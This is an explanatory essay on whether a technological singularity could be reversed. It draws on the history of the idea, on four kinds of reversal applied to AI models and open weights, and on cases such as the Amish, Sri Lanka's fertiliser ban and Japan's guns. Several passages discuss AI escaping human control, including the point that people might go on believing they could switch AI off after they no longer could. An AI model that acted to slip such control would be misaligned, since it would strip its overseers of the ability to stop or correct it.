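# Could a technological singularity be reversed? The difficulty of uninventing a technology

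## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to reverse one?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines take over invention and technology changes faster than people can control or predict. In most versions the machines are artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Once they design AI better than people do, each generation builds a more capable successor, and human institutions cannot keep pace. The idea is about seventy years old and was long treated as speculation, but in 2026 it became business news. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He wrote in his introduction to the text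 that it was evident the early stages had arrived (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026).

If such a period has begun or ever begins, people may want to stop it or return to how things were before. Whether they can do so depends partly on facts about machines and partly on what "singularity" and "reverse" mean.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first person known to have used "singularity" in this sense. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

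Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence, but von Neumann made a fuller argument in a magazine essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955). Human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, he reasoned, so faster technology mostly enlarges the area that each activity affects. From the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry could spread into new territory, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that industry caused. By the 1950s the affected area was close to the size of the Earth, leaving no room for further expansion. Von Neumann also argued that suppressing one obnoxious technology would not end the crisis, because technologies and the sciences beneath them depend so closely on one another. In the long run, only ending all technological progress would end it. This strong claim can be tested against the record of technologies that societies have banned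 or abandoned.

The mechanism that most people now associate with the singularity came from the British statistician I. J. Good, in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the first machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

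The loop could level off instead of exploding. Suppose each round of redesign yields *r* times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is *g*, the total is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is below 1, because good ideas become scarce faster than the designers improve, the total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's reasoning shows that a loop could exist, but it doesn't establish the value of *r*.

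Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term popular. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he listed were computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them, but that people, as "the initiators", could still choose the starting conditions. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers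 supposed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might stall before closing the gap.

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) based his case on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argued that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, because every stage supplies the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives the twenty-first century 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or roughly 20,000, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. By the same measure, the twentieth century had about 20 such years.

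Kurzweil conceded that these growth rates remain finite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as with 1/*x* at zero, and an exponential curve has no such point. The name is a metaphor for how the change would look to people living through it. This matters for reversal because the curve doesn't mark a date after which stopping becomes impossible. If there is such a date, it must result from something else, such as people's dependence on the machines.

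### Irreversible by definition, or out of control

Some definitions of a singularity rule out reversing it. Mucci (2024), in *What is the technological singularity?*, an explainer for IBM, describes a scenario in which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". In Kurzweil's definition, human life is "irreversibly transformed". If people restored the earlier state of affairs, then under either definition no singularity would have taken place. This follows from the wording alone, so it is not evidence about what an engineer or a government could actually do.

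Other writers require only that change escape human control. Vinge described a runaway "beyond any hope of control", a forecast that leaves open how long the runaway would last. *Welcome to the singularity*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune* (Kahn, 2026), reports a looser usage among technology executives, who mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. These definitions leave open whether a singularity could be reversed, because a process can escape control without escaping it for good. A forest fire that has got away from its crews may still run out of fuel, or the crews may contain it after rain, and the trees may or may not grow back. The outcome depends on fuel, weather and soil. A runaway in technology could similarly stall because *r* falls below 1, or end because people cut off the electricity and chips it depends on.

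The dispute over whether the singularity has begun stems partly from this ambiguity. In his July 2026 reply to Altman, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the executives proclaiming the singularity had not defined it. He also pointed out that people can still shut AI systems off, which he treats as evidence that no singularity has started. Clark sees no conflict between a singularity and human control, and the one he describes could still be halted for now. According to a report on his lecture by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, he judges that AI remains under human control but warns that only a few years are left to put safeguards in place.

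The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of the singularity to a fall into a black hole, which gives a reason to distrust the off-switch test. A traveller who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, notices no change. People might likewise go on believing that they could switch the machines off after they no longer could. The comparison is imperfect, though, because no known law guarantees that AI has such a boundary, as physics does for a black hole.

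Marcus's phrase "if we want to" also leaves unclear who "we" are. Every company may be able to shut down its own machines without anyone being able to stop the whole field. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that no actor is willing to stop alone.

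Some critics reject the idea of a singularity. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, calls it naive extrapolation from trends such as the growth of computing power, and argues that societies should debate the technological changes already under way. Even if he is right, people would still need to know whether they can stop, withdraw or undo a powerful technology that spreads quickly, such as today's AI.

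### Four kinds of reversal

Reversing a technology can mean four different things, and the petrol car shows how far apart they lie.

- **Stopping further development** would mean that engineers design no new petrol cars. Factories could go on building the present models, and drivers might notice little for years.
- **Withdrawing the car from use** would take it off the roads. If a government plans this over a set period, it is a phase-out. The drawings, machine tools and mechanics would still exist, so a later government could change its mind.
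- **Losing the ability to make cars** is uninvention: anyone who wanted one would have to invent it again. Destroying the drawings would not be enough, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which documents do not capture.
- **Undoing the car's effects** would mean taking its exhaust gases out of the air and rebuilding towns that planners laid out for driving. An empty road does neither.

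One kind of reversal can happen without the others. Catalytic converters undid part of the harm from exhaust fumes while people kept driving. A society could also forget how to build cars and still live in the suburbs that cars made possible.

The writers above are often talking about different kinds of reversal. Von Neumann doubted that people could stop one line of development and keep the rest. Marcus means withdrawal when he says that people can shut AI off, and he could be right even if Kurzweil is right that the effects on human life would be permanent.

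Applying the four kinds to AI requires a few terms. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through a very large body of data and adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model's outputs become useful. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in an ordinary file that anyone with access can copy. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and takes far fewer chips than training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

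| Kind of reversal | What it would mean for AI | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping further development | Nobody trains a more capable model | Existing models, still in daily use |
| Withdrawal from use | Nobody runs inference on the model | Stored weights, and the skill to train new models |
| Uninvention | No weights survive, and nobody knows how to train a model | The effects of past use |
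| Undoing the effects | Work, institutions and the balance of power return to their earlier state | Possibly the technology itself |

A company that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model by turning off its own service. Once the company publishes the weights, copies exist on machines it does not control. Someone with a stored copy of the weights, private or published, can restart the model without retraining it.

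### When a change is practically irreversible

For any of the four, "impossible" can be too strong a word and "difficult" too weak. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) offers a standard in between. It defines a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred. This definition builds on Aviel Verbruggen's account, in which a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, if people could undo them only at enormous cost or not at all, and if nothing else can serve the same purpose as whatever the change produced, damaged or wiped out.

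This differs from impossibility in principle, which would require a law of nature or logic to prevent reversal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid that stronger claim because it is hard to be sure of. Their standard also excludes changes that are merely expensive to reverse. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The switch was expensive and disruptive, but a motivated government had the means to make it and could have paid to change back.

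The standard is clearer in some of their examples than in others. Eliminating electricity would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade depend on it. People could physically switch off the power stations tomorrow, but hardly anyone would accept the consequences, so the line between extreme harm and practical impossibility is blurred here. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers judge the risks of war, and since the world knows how to build them, scrapping the warheads would not restore the earlier judgment. The QWERTY keyboard, which its maker patented in 1878, is an example of lock-in, because so many people use it that it remains the best choice for each new typist, even if another layout would have served better. It is the weakest of the three cases, since a determined government could probably retrain its typists, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call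 a change of layout only "very unlikely".

Under their definition, whether something counts as reversible depends on when it is judged, because will, knowledge and resources all change. Advanced AI might even undo things that people had thought practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of inequalities left by colonialism, but add that AI could equally entrench them. A singularity could therefore make more things reversible in general, yet reduce what humans themselves can reverse. Knowledge and resources would grow very quickly, but the groups that wanted to go back might not have them.

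## Would halting technology also halt the species that invents it?

Von Neumann believed that only stopping all technological progress would end the crisis he described. A common reply to such proposals is that people and their tools are inseparable, so halting technology would halt humanity too. If that is true, anyone who wants humanity to survive must reject a general halt, however dangerous technology becomes.

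The claim circulates as a slogan and has no single author. As an argument it runs:

1. Humanity cannot continue without technology.
2. Halting technology would leave humanity without it.
3. Therefore, halting technology would end humanity.

The conclusion follows only if "technology" means the same thing in both premises. The word may mean the activity of inventing, the tools and crops that people already use, or future inventions that could protect them from a disaster. Each meaning produces a different claim, with different defenders and evidence.

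### Inventing as part of human nature

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, comes closest to arguing that people would stop being human if they stopped inventing. In *The World Without Technology*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he points out that no human group has ever lived without at least a few bone knives, sharpened sticks or stone hammers. Human ancestors were chipping stone scrapers 2.5 million years ago, around the time their brains began to grow. Kelly counts anything a mind designs as technology, including law, calendars and beaver dams. He calls the whole connected system of human inventions the "technium" and concludes that humanity could not continue without it.

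A definition this broad makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. If calendars are technology, then halting technology would mean preventing people from designing anything. No government has proposed that, and a government can ban a weapon without banning calendars.

Kelly's own chronology also includes long periods when people used tools but invented few new ones. By 100,000 years ago at the latest, he writes, people looked just like people today, yet their tools hardly changed for the next 50,000 years. Invention then sped up, but 20,000 years ago people still had only about 40 kinds of tools. *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, likewise describes early periods in which tens of thousands of years passed without much accumulation. If the makers of those tools were human, humans can survive for a very long time while inventing almost nothing.

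Kelly could answer that the earlier toolmakers were not yet fully human. He thinks that language appeared about 50,000 years ago and changed how minds worked, and he uses the name "Sapiens" only for the people who came after. But this makes the claim true by definition, much as some definitions of a singularity make it irreversible. A population that gave up inventing would no longer count as "human", though it might live on for another 50,000 years.

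Researchers disagree about whether the change was sudden. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old, which suggests that inventiveness grew gradually. Circumstances may explain much of the slow pace. For example, Kelly mentions that a group had trouble passing on what it knew when few adults lived long enough to become grandparents.

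A more modest version of the argument withstands these objections. The capacity to invent may be part of human nature, even though its use varies with circumstances. A permanent halt would then need constant enforcement, because every generation would produce new inventors. It doesn't follow that people would die if the enforcement worked. The argument also depends on humans being the inventors, which would change if machines could invent.

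### What the Amish refuse and what they invent

The Amish, Christian communities in North America, decide together which technologies to accept. Kelly visited several of these communities for *Amish Hackers*, another essay on his blog. He found that a new device usually enters through one enthusiast, who asks the bishop for permission to try it. The bishop agrees on condition that the enthusiast will give it up if it proves harmful, and the neighbours watch what happens. After one such trial, the elders ruled against credit cards because some farmers had run up debts and their families had to help them out. Many communities settled on a shared telephone booth at the end of the driveway, which allowed business calls but discouraged idle talk.

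*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, an MIT Press Reader article by a researcher who spent three years in Amish communities, calls the Amish "technology-agnostic", meaning that they care little about how a device works and a great deal about what it would do to the community. Many refuse electricity from the public grid because it would tie their homes to the outside world, but they run workshops on compressed air from diesel engines.

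The Amish refuse some technologies, and this has not put their survival at risk. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years, because families have five or more children on average and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults.

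The Amish have not stopped inventing either. Their mechanics replace the electric motors in blenders and sewing machines with air-powered ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed the maker of a restricted computer for "Plain" communities, a group that includes the Amish and some Mennonites. The computer runs free office, design and route-planning software, and the maker estimates sales of 400 a year. Some communities welcomed it, while others banned it because they considered it too similar to an ordinary computer.

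The Amish are now sorting artificial intelligence in the same way. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a young man in Ohio whose church bans smartphones and who used a flip phone to call ChatGPT and ask about an excavator. Such use is rare. Marcus Yoder, of a local heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people.

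So an inventive people can turn down inventions as a group, and for generations. It is less clear how far this extends to a whole species, because the Amish live inside a society that has turned down very little. Kelly saw them hire vans with outside drivers, spread chemical fertiliser and plant genetically modified maize. Their restraint also limits what their children can become. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, Kelly said that an Amish boy can become a farmer or perhaps a tradesman, but not a mathematician or a symphony musician, and that a girl can expect to be a housewife. He had seen no sign of the wider society learning to give things up as a group. His record of past prohibitions provides separate evidence on whether such refusals last.

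### Dependence on the technology people already have

In the same talk, Kelly made the much starker claim that humans would die within six weeks if every piece of technology disappeared, down to the last knife and scraper. The figure is loose. The writer Derek Sivers records it as "a few months" in his notes on Kelly's book, and neither estimate comes with a calculation.

*The World Without Technology* gives reasons to think humans would not survive without technology. Kelly imagines a beam that destroys every invention on Earth and then prevents people from making new ones. Without weapons, people would become prey for wolves and other predators. Poor food would lower women's fertility, and wild land could not feed billions of foragers. His figures make this last point persuasive, since he puts the world's population just before farming began at about 8 million, roughly a thousandth of today's.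 But he also pictures the survivors retreating to a few remote refuges, as gorillas and chimpanzees have done, so nearly everyone would die but the species would not quite go extinct. The argument also depends on the beam preventing new inventions, because Kelly concedes that people would start making new tools at once if it only destroyed the old ones.

Some of this dependence may be biological. In his cooking hypothesis, the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking softened food and released more of its energy, which let human ancestors evolve smaller teeth and guts and support larger brains. He dates this change to nearly two million years ago, with *Homo erectus*. The timing is controversial because widely accepted traces of fire use go back only about a million years. Kelly dates the first crude cooking to about 250,000 years ago, but he accepts the general idea. He calls cooking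 an external stomach and says that people can live on raw food but find it very hard to have children on that diet.

Even if Wrangham is right about everything and humans depend on fire, a society could ban all new inventions and still cook, because it already has fire.

The geologist Peter Haff described a wider kind of dependence. He used the word "technosphere" for the worldwide network of transport, communication, power supply, bureaucracy and other systems, and treated people as parts of it. Most of them cannot control the network, and in their present numbers they could not live without it. This fits a modern city, whose residents would soon go hungry if deliveries stopped. But it concerns the network as a whole, which can lose individual parts. Cities could give up gas street lamps, for example, because electric ones replaced them.

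### Half of humanity and synthetic nitrogen

Nobody has found a way to replace nitrogen fertiliser at full scale. Plants need nitrogen, which makes up 78 percent of the air, but they cannot use it in that form. The chemist Fritz Haber discovered how to combine it with hydrogen over iron, at high pressure and temperature, to make ammonia, which can be turned into fertiliser that plants can use. He filed his patent in 1908, and Carl Bosch developed the process for industry.

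*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that nitrogen fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia fed 48 percent of the world's population in 2008. The estimate compares the actual world with one that never had the fertiliser, so it depends on how much farming would have improved anyway. The paper assumes that other advances would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000.

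A rough calculation shows how that assumption affects the share. They estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. With a 20 percent improvement from other advances and no synthetic nitrogen, it would have supported 1.9 × 1.2, or about 2.3. The difference of 2.0 people is 47 percent of 4.3, very close to the published share. If other advances had raised productivity by 50 percent instead, the share would drop to about a third. The geographer Vaclav Smil, in *Detonator of the population explosion*, had earlier put the share at almost two-fifths, and according to Our World in Data, a statistics website, published estimates tend to converge.

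The world now has about 8.3 billion people. If 48 percent of them still live on food that farmers could not have grown without synthetic nitrogen, that is roughly 4 billion people.

The half of humanity that may depend on synthetic ammonia would not all die if supplies fell somewhat. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat. Much of the rest escaped into air and water. With less waste and less meat, the world could feed the same number of people with less fertiliser. Losing the process entirely could leave far fewer people alive, but it need not cause extinction. Before Haber's patent, humanity had always lived without synthetic ammonia, at populations below two billion.

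### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka tried giving up synthetic fertiliser in 2021. According to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025), the official plan had been to shift gradually, and as late as September 2020 the agriculture minister was planning to increase organic fertiliser use by up to 30 percent over three years. But on 22 April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides. The ban became law on 6 May, with immediate effect.

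The government gave public health as its reason, in particular a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause. Drechsel and colleagues found no study that justified a nationwide ban on those grounds. The government also had a financial motive, because the country was running out of foreign currency and spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser imports and subsidies.

Because Sri Lanka imported more than 95 percent of its fertiliser, the ban came close to a complete withdrawal. *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) found that imports fell by more than 99 percent within four months. Organic fertiliser never made up more than 4 percent of the total. In the main growing season, rice yields fell by about 25 percent after allowing for the weather. An earlier version of the study, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023),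 reported a 32 percent fall, with no change in the area planted with rice.

Farmers protested, and the plantation companies, which grow tea and other export crops, put strong pressure on the government. The government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021, after less than seven months. Fertiliser did not return at once, because the country still lacked the foreign currency to buy it. Average rice yields in the main season of 2023/24 were still about 14 percent below their level before the ban, according to official data reported by the University of California, Davis.

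The ban also failed to save money. In Ghose and colleagues' economic model, it cut agricultural exports by $596 million, more than the yearly fertiliser bill. The average welfare loss was equivalent to a 7.3 percent fall in income. Farmers, who could not take their land elsewhere, lost about 19.5 percent, while workers who could move to other industries lost only 0.7 percent.

A slower transition would have helped, but not enough. Drechsel and colleagues compared the nitrogen available from the country's compost, manure, rice straw and other organic sources with what its crops need. Rice alone takes up about 66,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Based on their cost figures, the shortfall would have been roughly 54,000 tonnes if farmers had used every source available in 2021. After several years of investment in waste collection and composting, it would still have been about 32,000 tonnes. Compost's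 bulk was another obstacle, since about 2.4 tonnes of good compost supply as much nitrogen as 100 kilograms of urea, a common synthetic fertiliser.

The episode could overstate or understate how much people depend on fertiliser. The ban also covered pesticides, so the loss of fertiliser may not explain the whole fall in yields. But Sri Lanka could buy rice from countries that still used fertiliser, and its rice imports rose dramatically. A worldwide ban would have left no such suppliers.

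The size of the cut matters, because a society that cannot do without a technology may still be able to use much less of it. In 2026, war between the United States and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a third of the fertiliser traded by sea. Ghose and colleagues modelled the effect on Sri Lanka of a 36 percent cut in fertiliser supply. In their model, rice yields fell by only 4.7 percent and average welfare by about 0.2 percent of income.

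### Stagnation as a slow danger

None of this rules out a halt that leaves existing technology in place. The argument against such a halt is that a species that stops inventing will eventually face a disaster it could have learned to prevent.

Bostrom lists permanent stagnation among the existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In that scenario, people survive but never develop the technological abilities open to them. He sees this mainly as a loss of value, because a stagnant humanity could live on for a very long time.

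*Why safety is not safe* (rwallace, 2009), an essay on the web forum Less Wrong, connects technological stagnation with extinction. It begins with a story set in the year 3009, when people travel by horse-drawn cart. A librarian reads about people who once flew to the Moon and tries, without success, to discover what ended their civilisation. Long afterwards, through nobody's fault, humanity dies out as the Sun grows brighter and the climate becomes hard for life to bear.

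The argument behind the story draws on the history of Chinese seafaring. In the fifteenth century, Chinese ocean-going ships were arguably better than European ones, and Admiral Zheng He's fleets reached East Africa. By the sixteenth century the fleets were gone, for political reasons whose deeper causes historians still debate. European seafaring continued, so the loss was confined to China. Globalisation may remove that safeguard by joining all countries into one civilisation. If it stalls, there will be no other civilisation to continue, and only settlements in space could create one. The essay adds that people notice sudden, violent dangers much more readily than slow ones, so they are likely to overrate the risks of progress and underrate the risks of stagnation.

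The comparison is suggestive, but China survived the loss of its fleets. Stagnation would cause extinction only if a later danger arrived, and a pause, unlike a permanent halt, may end before one does. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* of a natural disaster that would destroy humanity and that further progress would have prevented. A pause of *T* years then adds a risk of about *h* × *T*. Humans have survived natural hazards for at least 100,000 years, mostly with very simple tools. This suggests that *h* is not much greater than 1 in 100,000, although only the descendants of survivors could make this observation.

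At that rate, a fifty-year pause adds a risk of 0.05 percent, or one chance in 2,000. A permanent halt carries the same risk every year, and after 100,000 years the chance of destruction reaches 63 percent. For survival, then, the risk of stagnation is a strong reason not to give up invention forever but a weak reason not to pause for fifty years. A pause can do serious harm in other ways. The same essay estimates that more than fifty million people die every year because we lack better technology, and some of those deaths would continue for longer if medical research paused.

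The calculation leaves out the risks of new technology. One reader replied to the essay that the disagreement is about how likely stagnation is compared with catastrophe from new inventions. If a fifty-year pause lowered the chance of a fatal accident with some new technology by even one percentage point, it would remove twenty times as much risk as it added.

Few people argue for a permanent halt. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible, H.F. asked why humanity should not accept its present condition for 10,000 years or more and never build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. H.F. reported that most people in the movement thought such a future undesirable. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a shutdown of advanced AI training, would not say that humanity should never build artificial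 general intelligence. In January 2024, H.F. added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

If no company or country is willing to stop alone, a pause has to be worldwide to work. But a worldwide pause would leave no outsider to restart progress if the rules outlived their purpose, so it would need a way to end. Restarting after a pause is different from recovering after a collapse, because a society that pauses one line of research keeps its mines and power stations running. Some readers of *Why safety is not safe* worried that civilisation might never recover from a collapse, because the ores and fuels that are easy to reach would already have been used up. Others answered that the ruins would be full of steel and copper.

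### Where the argument breaks

The slogan is persuasive because it treats stopping one technology as stopping all technology, and an end to inventing technology as an end to using it. These proposals would have very different consequences.

| | One technology | All technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop inventing** | Existing food, medicine and power remain; people lose whatever the new technology would have brought | People can live on what they have for a time, but new dangers go unanswered |
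| **Stop using** | Anything from a minor inconvenience, as with Amish credit cards, to famine, as with fertiliser worldwide | Billions die, and extinction becomes possible |

The claim is true, or nearly true, only if people stop using all technology. Almost every real proposal to restrain a technology belongs in the left-hand column. A ban on training more capable AI models, for example, would not deprive farms of fertiliser. To defeat such a proposal, an opponent would have to show that people need that particular technology, and Kelly's six-week figure is not evidence of that.

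Two objections make the boundaries in the table less firm. One, from von Neumann, is that technologies are too interdependent to give up one at a time. Kelly makes a similar point about his mobile phone, which he reckons needs about 1,000 other technologies. But the dependence in his example is mostly one-way, since people made glass for thousands of years before there were phones that needed it. Recent inventions that little else depends on yet are the easiest to give up, and old ones such as electricity are the hardest.

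The other objection is that a society must keep inventing just to keep what it has. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and crop diseases overcome the defences that breeders gave to older varieties. If all invention stopped, society would lose the use of its drugs and crop varieties one by one. This is a strong objection to halting all invention, but it applies to halting one technology only if that technology is needed to maintain the others.

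A technology can also move from one part of the table to another as people come to rely on it. When Haber filed his patent for synthesizing ammonia, the world could have left the process undeveloped without taking food from anyone, but a century later about half of humanity depended on it for food.

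## Have societies ever given up a working technology?

Kevin Kelly doubted that the wider world could refuse inventions as the Amish do. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his website, he searched the last 1,000 years for large-scale bans on technologies and found about 40. He counted only official bans on a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture.

Most bans on technologies have been short, according to Kevin Kelly's 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. Ming China forbade ocean-going exploration ships for three centuries and Italy forbade silk reeling for two, but Kelly found few other bans that lasted as long. The guild of French scribes, for example, kept printing out of Paris for only 20 years. When he plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, the later bans were shorter. He thinks this is because technologies now replace one another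 faster, so a banned technology is soon obsolete. He concludes that bans can only delay a technology.

### What Kelly's chart leaves out

The chart includes only bans that had ended, and this alone could produce the downward trend. A ban from 1990 can appear only if it was short, because a long one would still be in force, whereas even a long ban from 1600 has had time to end.

Suppose that in every century bans lasted between 0 and 300 years, with all lengths equally common. By 2010 every ban from 1600 would have ended, and their average length would be 150 years. The chart would include only those bans from 1910 that lasted less than 100 years, and they would average 50 years. For bans from 1990 the average would be 10. The chart would slope steeply downward even though bans had not become shorter. Kelly may still be right about the trend, but to show it he would also have to count the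 bans still in force.

His count also includes bans that hardly anyone obeyed. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, and Kelly counts the ban as lasting 50 years. Yet he quotes the historian David Bachrach, who found it not at all effective and said the crossbow remained the leading hand-held missile weapon of the period. Some of the long bans are doubtful too. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering dangerous inventions, Anders Sandberg calls the Chinese sea bans "highly debatable" in content, length and effect. Officials meant them to suppress piracy and revolt, and enforced them more strictly under some dynasties than others.

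Even an accurate list of short bans would not prove that bans fail. Kelly observes that most of these bans lasted about as long as a technology normally takes to become obsolete. He treats this as a sign of futility, but a ban that keeps a weapon out of use until it is obsolete has achieved its purpose.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's guns are the most dramatic case on Kelly's list, and his figures for them vary. The ban lasts a century in *The Futility of Prohibition*, three centuries in *What Technology Wants*, and 200 years in *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, another essay on The Technium. That essay tells the story at most length. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, local smiths copied them, and guns were deciding battles before 1600. The Japanese then came to despise them as vulgar weapons that killed indiscriminately. The government centralised production, banished guns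 from the country by 1668, and warriors went back to the sword until Commodore Perry forced the gun's return in 1879. (Perry's American warships in fact arrived in 1853.)

According to *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), most English-language accounts of Japan giving up guns come from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and that the country became almost free of them. Historians of Japan have rejected this account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it.

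In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice his officials cared mainly about who carried swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, and feudal lords' territories, called domains, counted these guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. After the uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his domain, but his successor returned them in 1639.

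Enomoto names David Howell among the historians outside Japan who have refuted Perrin. Howell sees village guns as farm tools for much of the Edo period (1603 to the 1860s). *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) builds on his work and cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period. Warriors also kept their guns and made marksmanship a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

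The government did restrict guns, sometimes severely. A survey in Matsumoto covered 1,040 guns, and officials confiscated 500. Of the 540 that villagers kept, 439 were for scaring animals off the fields, 87 for hunting and only 14 for self-defence. Villagers needed a licence to use a gun and permission to replace one. Gunmaking also shrank. The city of Sakai had 82 gunsmiths at its peak and about 20 by 1715. They could sell only with official approval, so they had little reason to improve their designs.

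Of the four kinds of reversal, Japan came closest to stopping further development. People went on using guns, and smiths never lost the ability to make them. Peace explains the decline better than contempt for a dishonourable weapon, since the warriors who supposedly felt that contempt also studied marksmanship. After the uprising ended in 1638, Japan had no serious civil war for more than two centuries and avoided foreign wars until the nineteenth century, so its rulers had little use for better guns.

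Japan's large-scale disarmament came in 1945, when the occupying Allied forces ordered it. Police searched homes for weapons, and in some prefectures foreign troops did too. According to Enomoto, the authorities had collected more than 800,000 handguns, machine guns and rifles and almost 900,000 Japanese swords by the end of March 1946. The country's strict gun law grew out of that campaign. A government can evidently take a common weapon away from most of its people, but Japan's did so after losing a war and under foreign occupation.

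### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The best-documented worldwide phase-out is that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. These chemicals release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists found in the 1980s that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it came into force in 1989. The treaty banned production from 2010, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. The World Meteorological Organization reports that the treaty has ended more than 99 percent of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

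Some producers cheated. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, announced that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, were rising again. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts the increase at more than 13,000 tonnes a year, which took emissions about 25 percent above their 2002 to 2012 average. At least 40 to 60 percent of the increase came from eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

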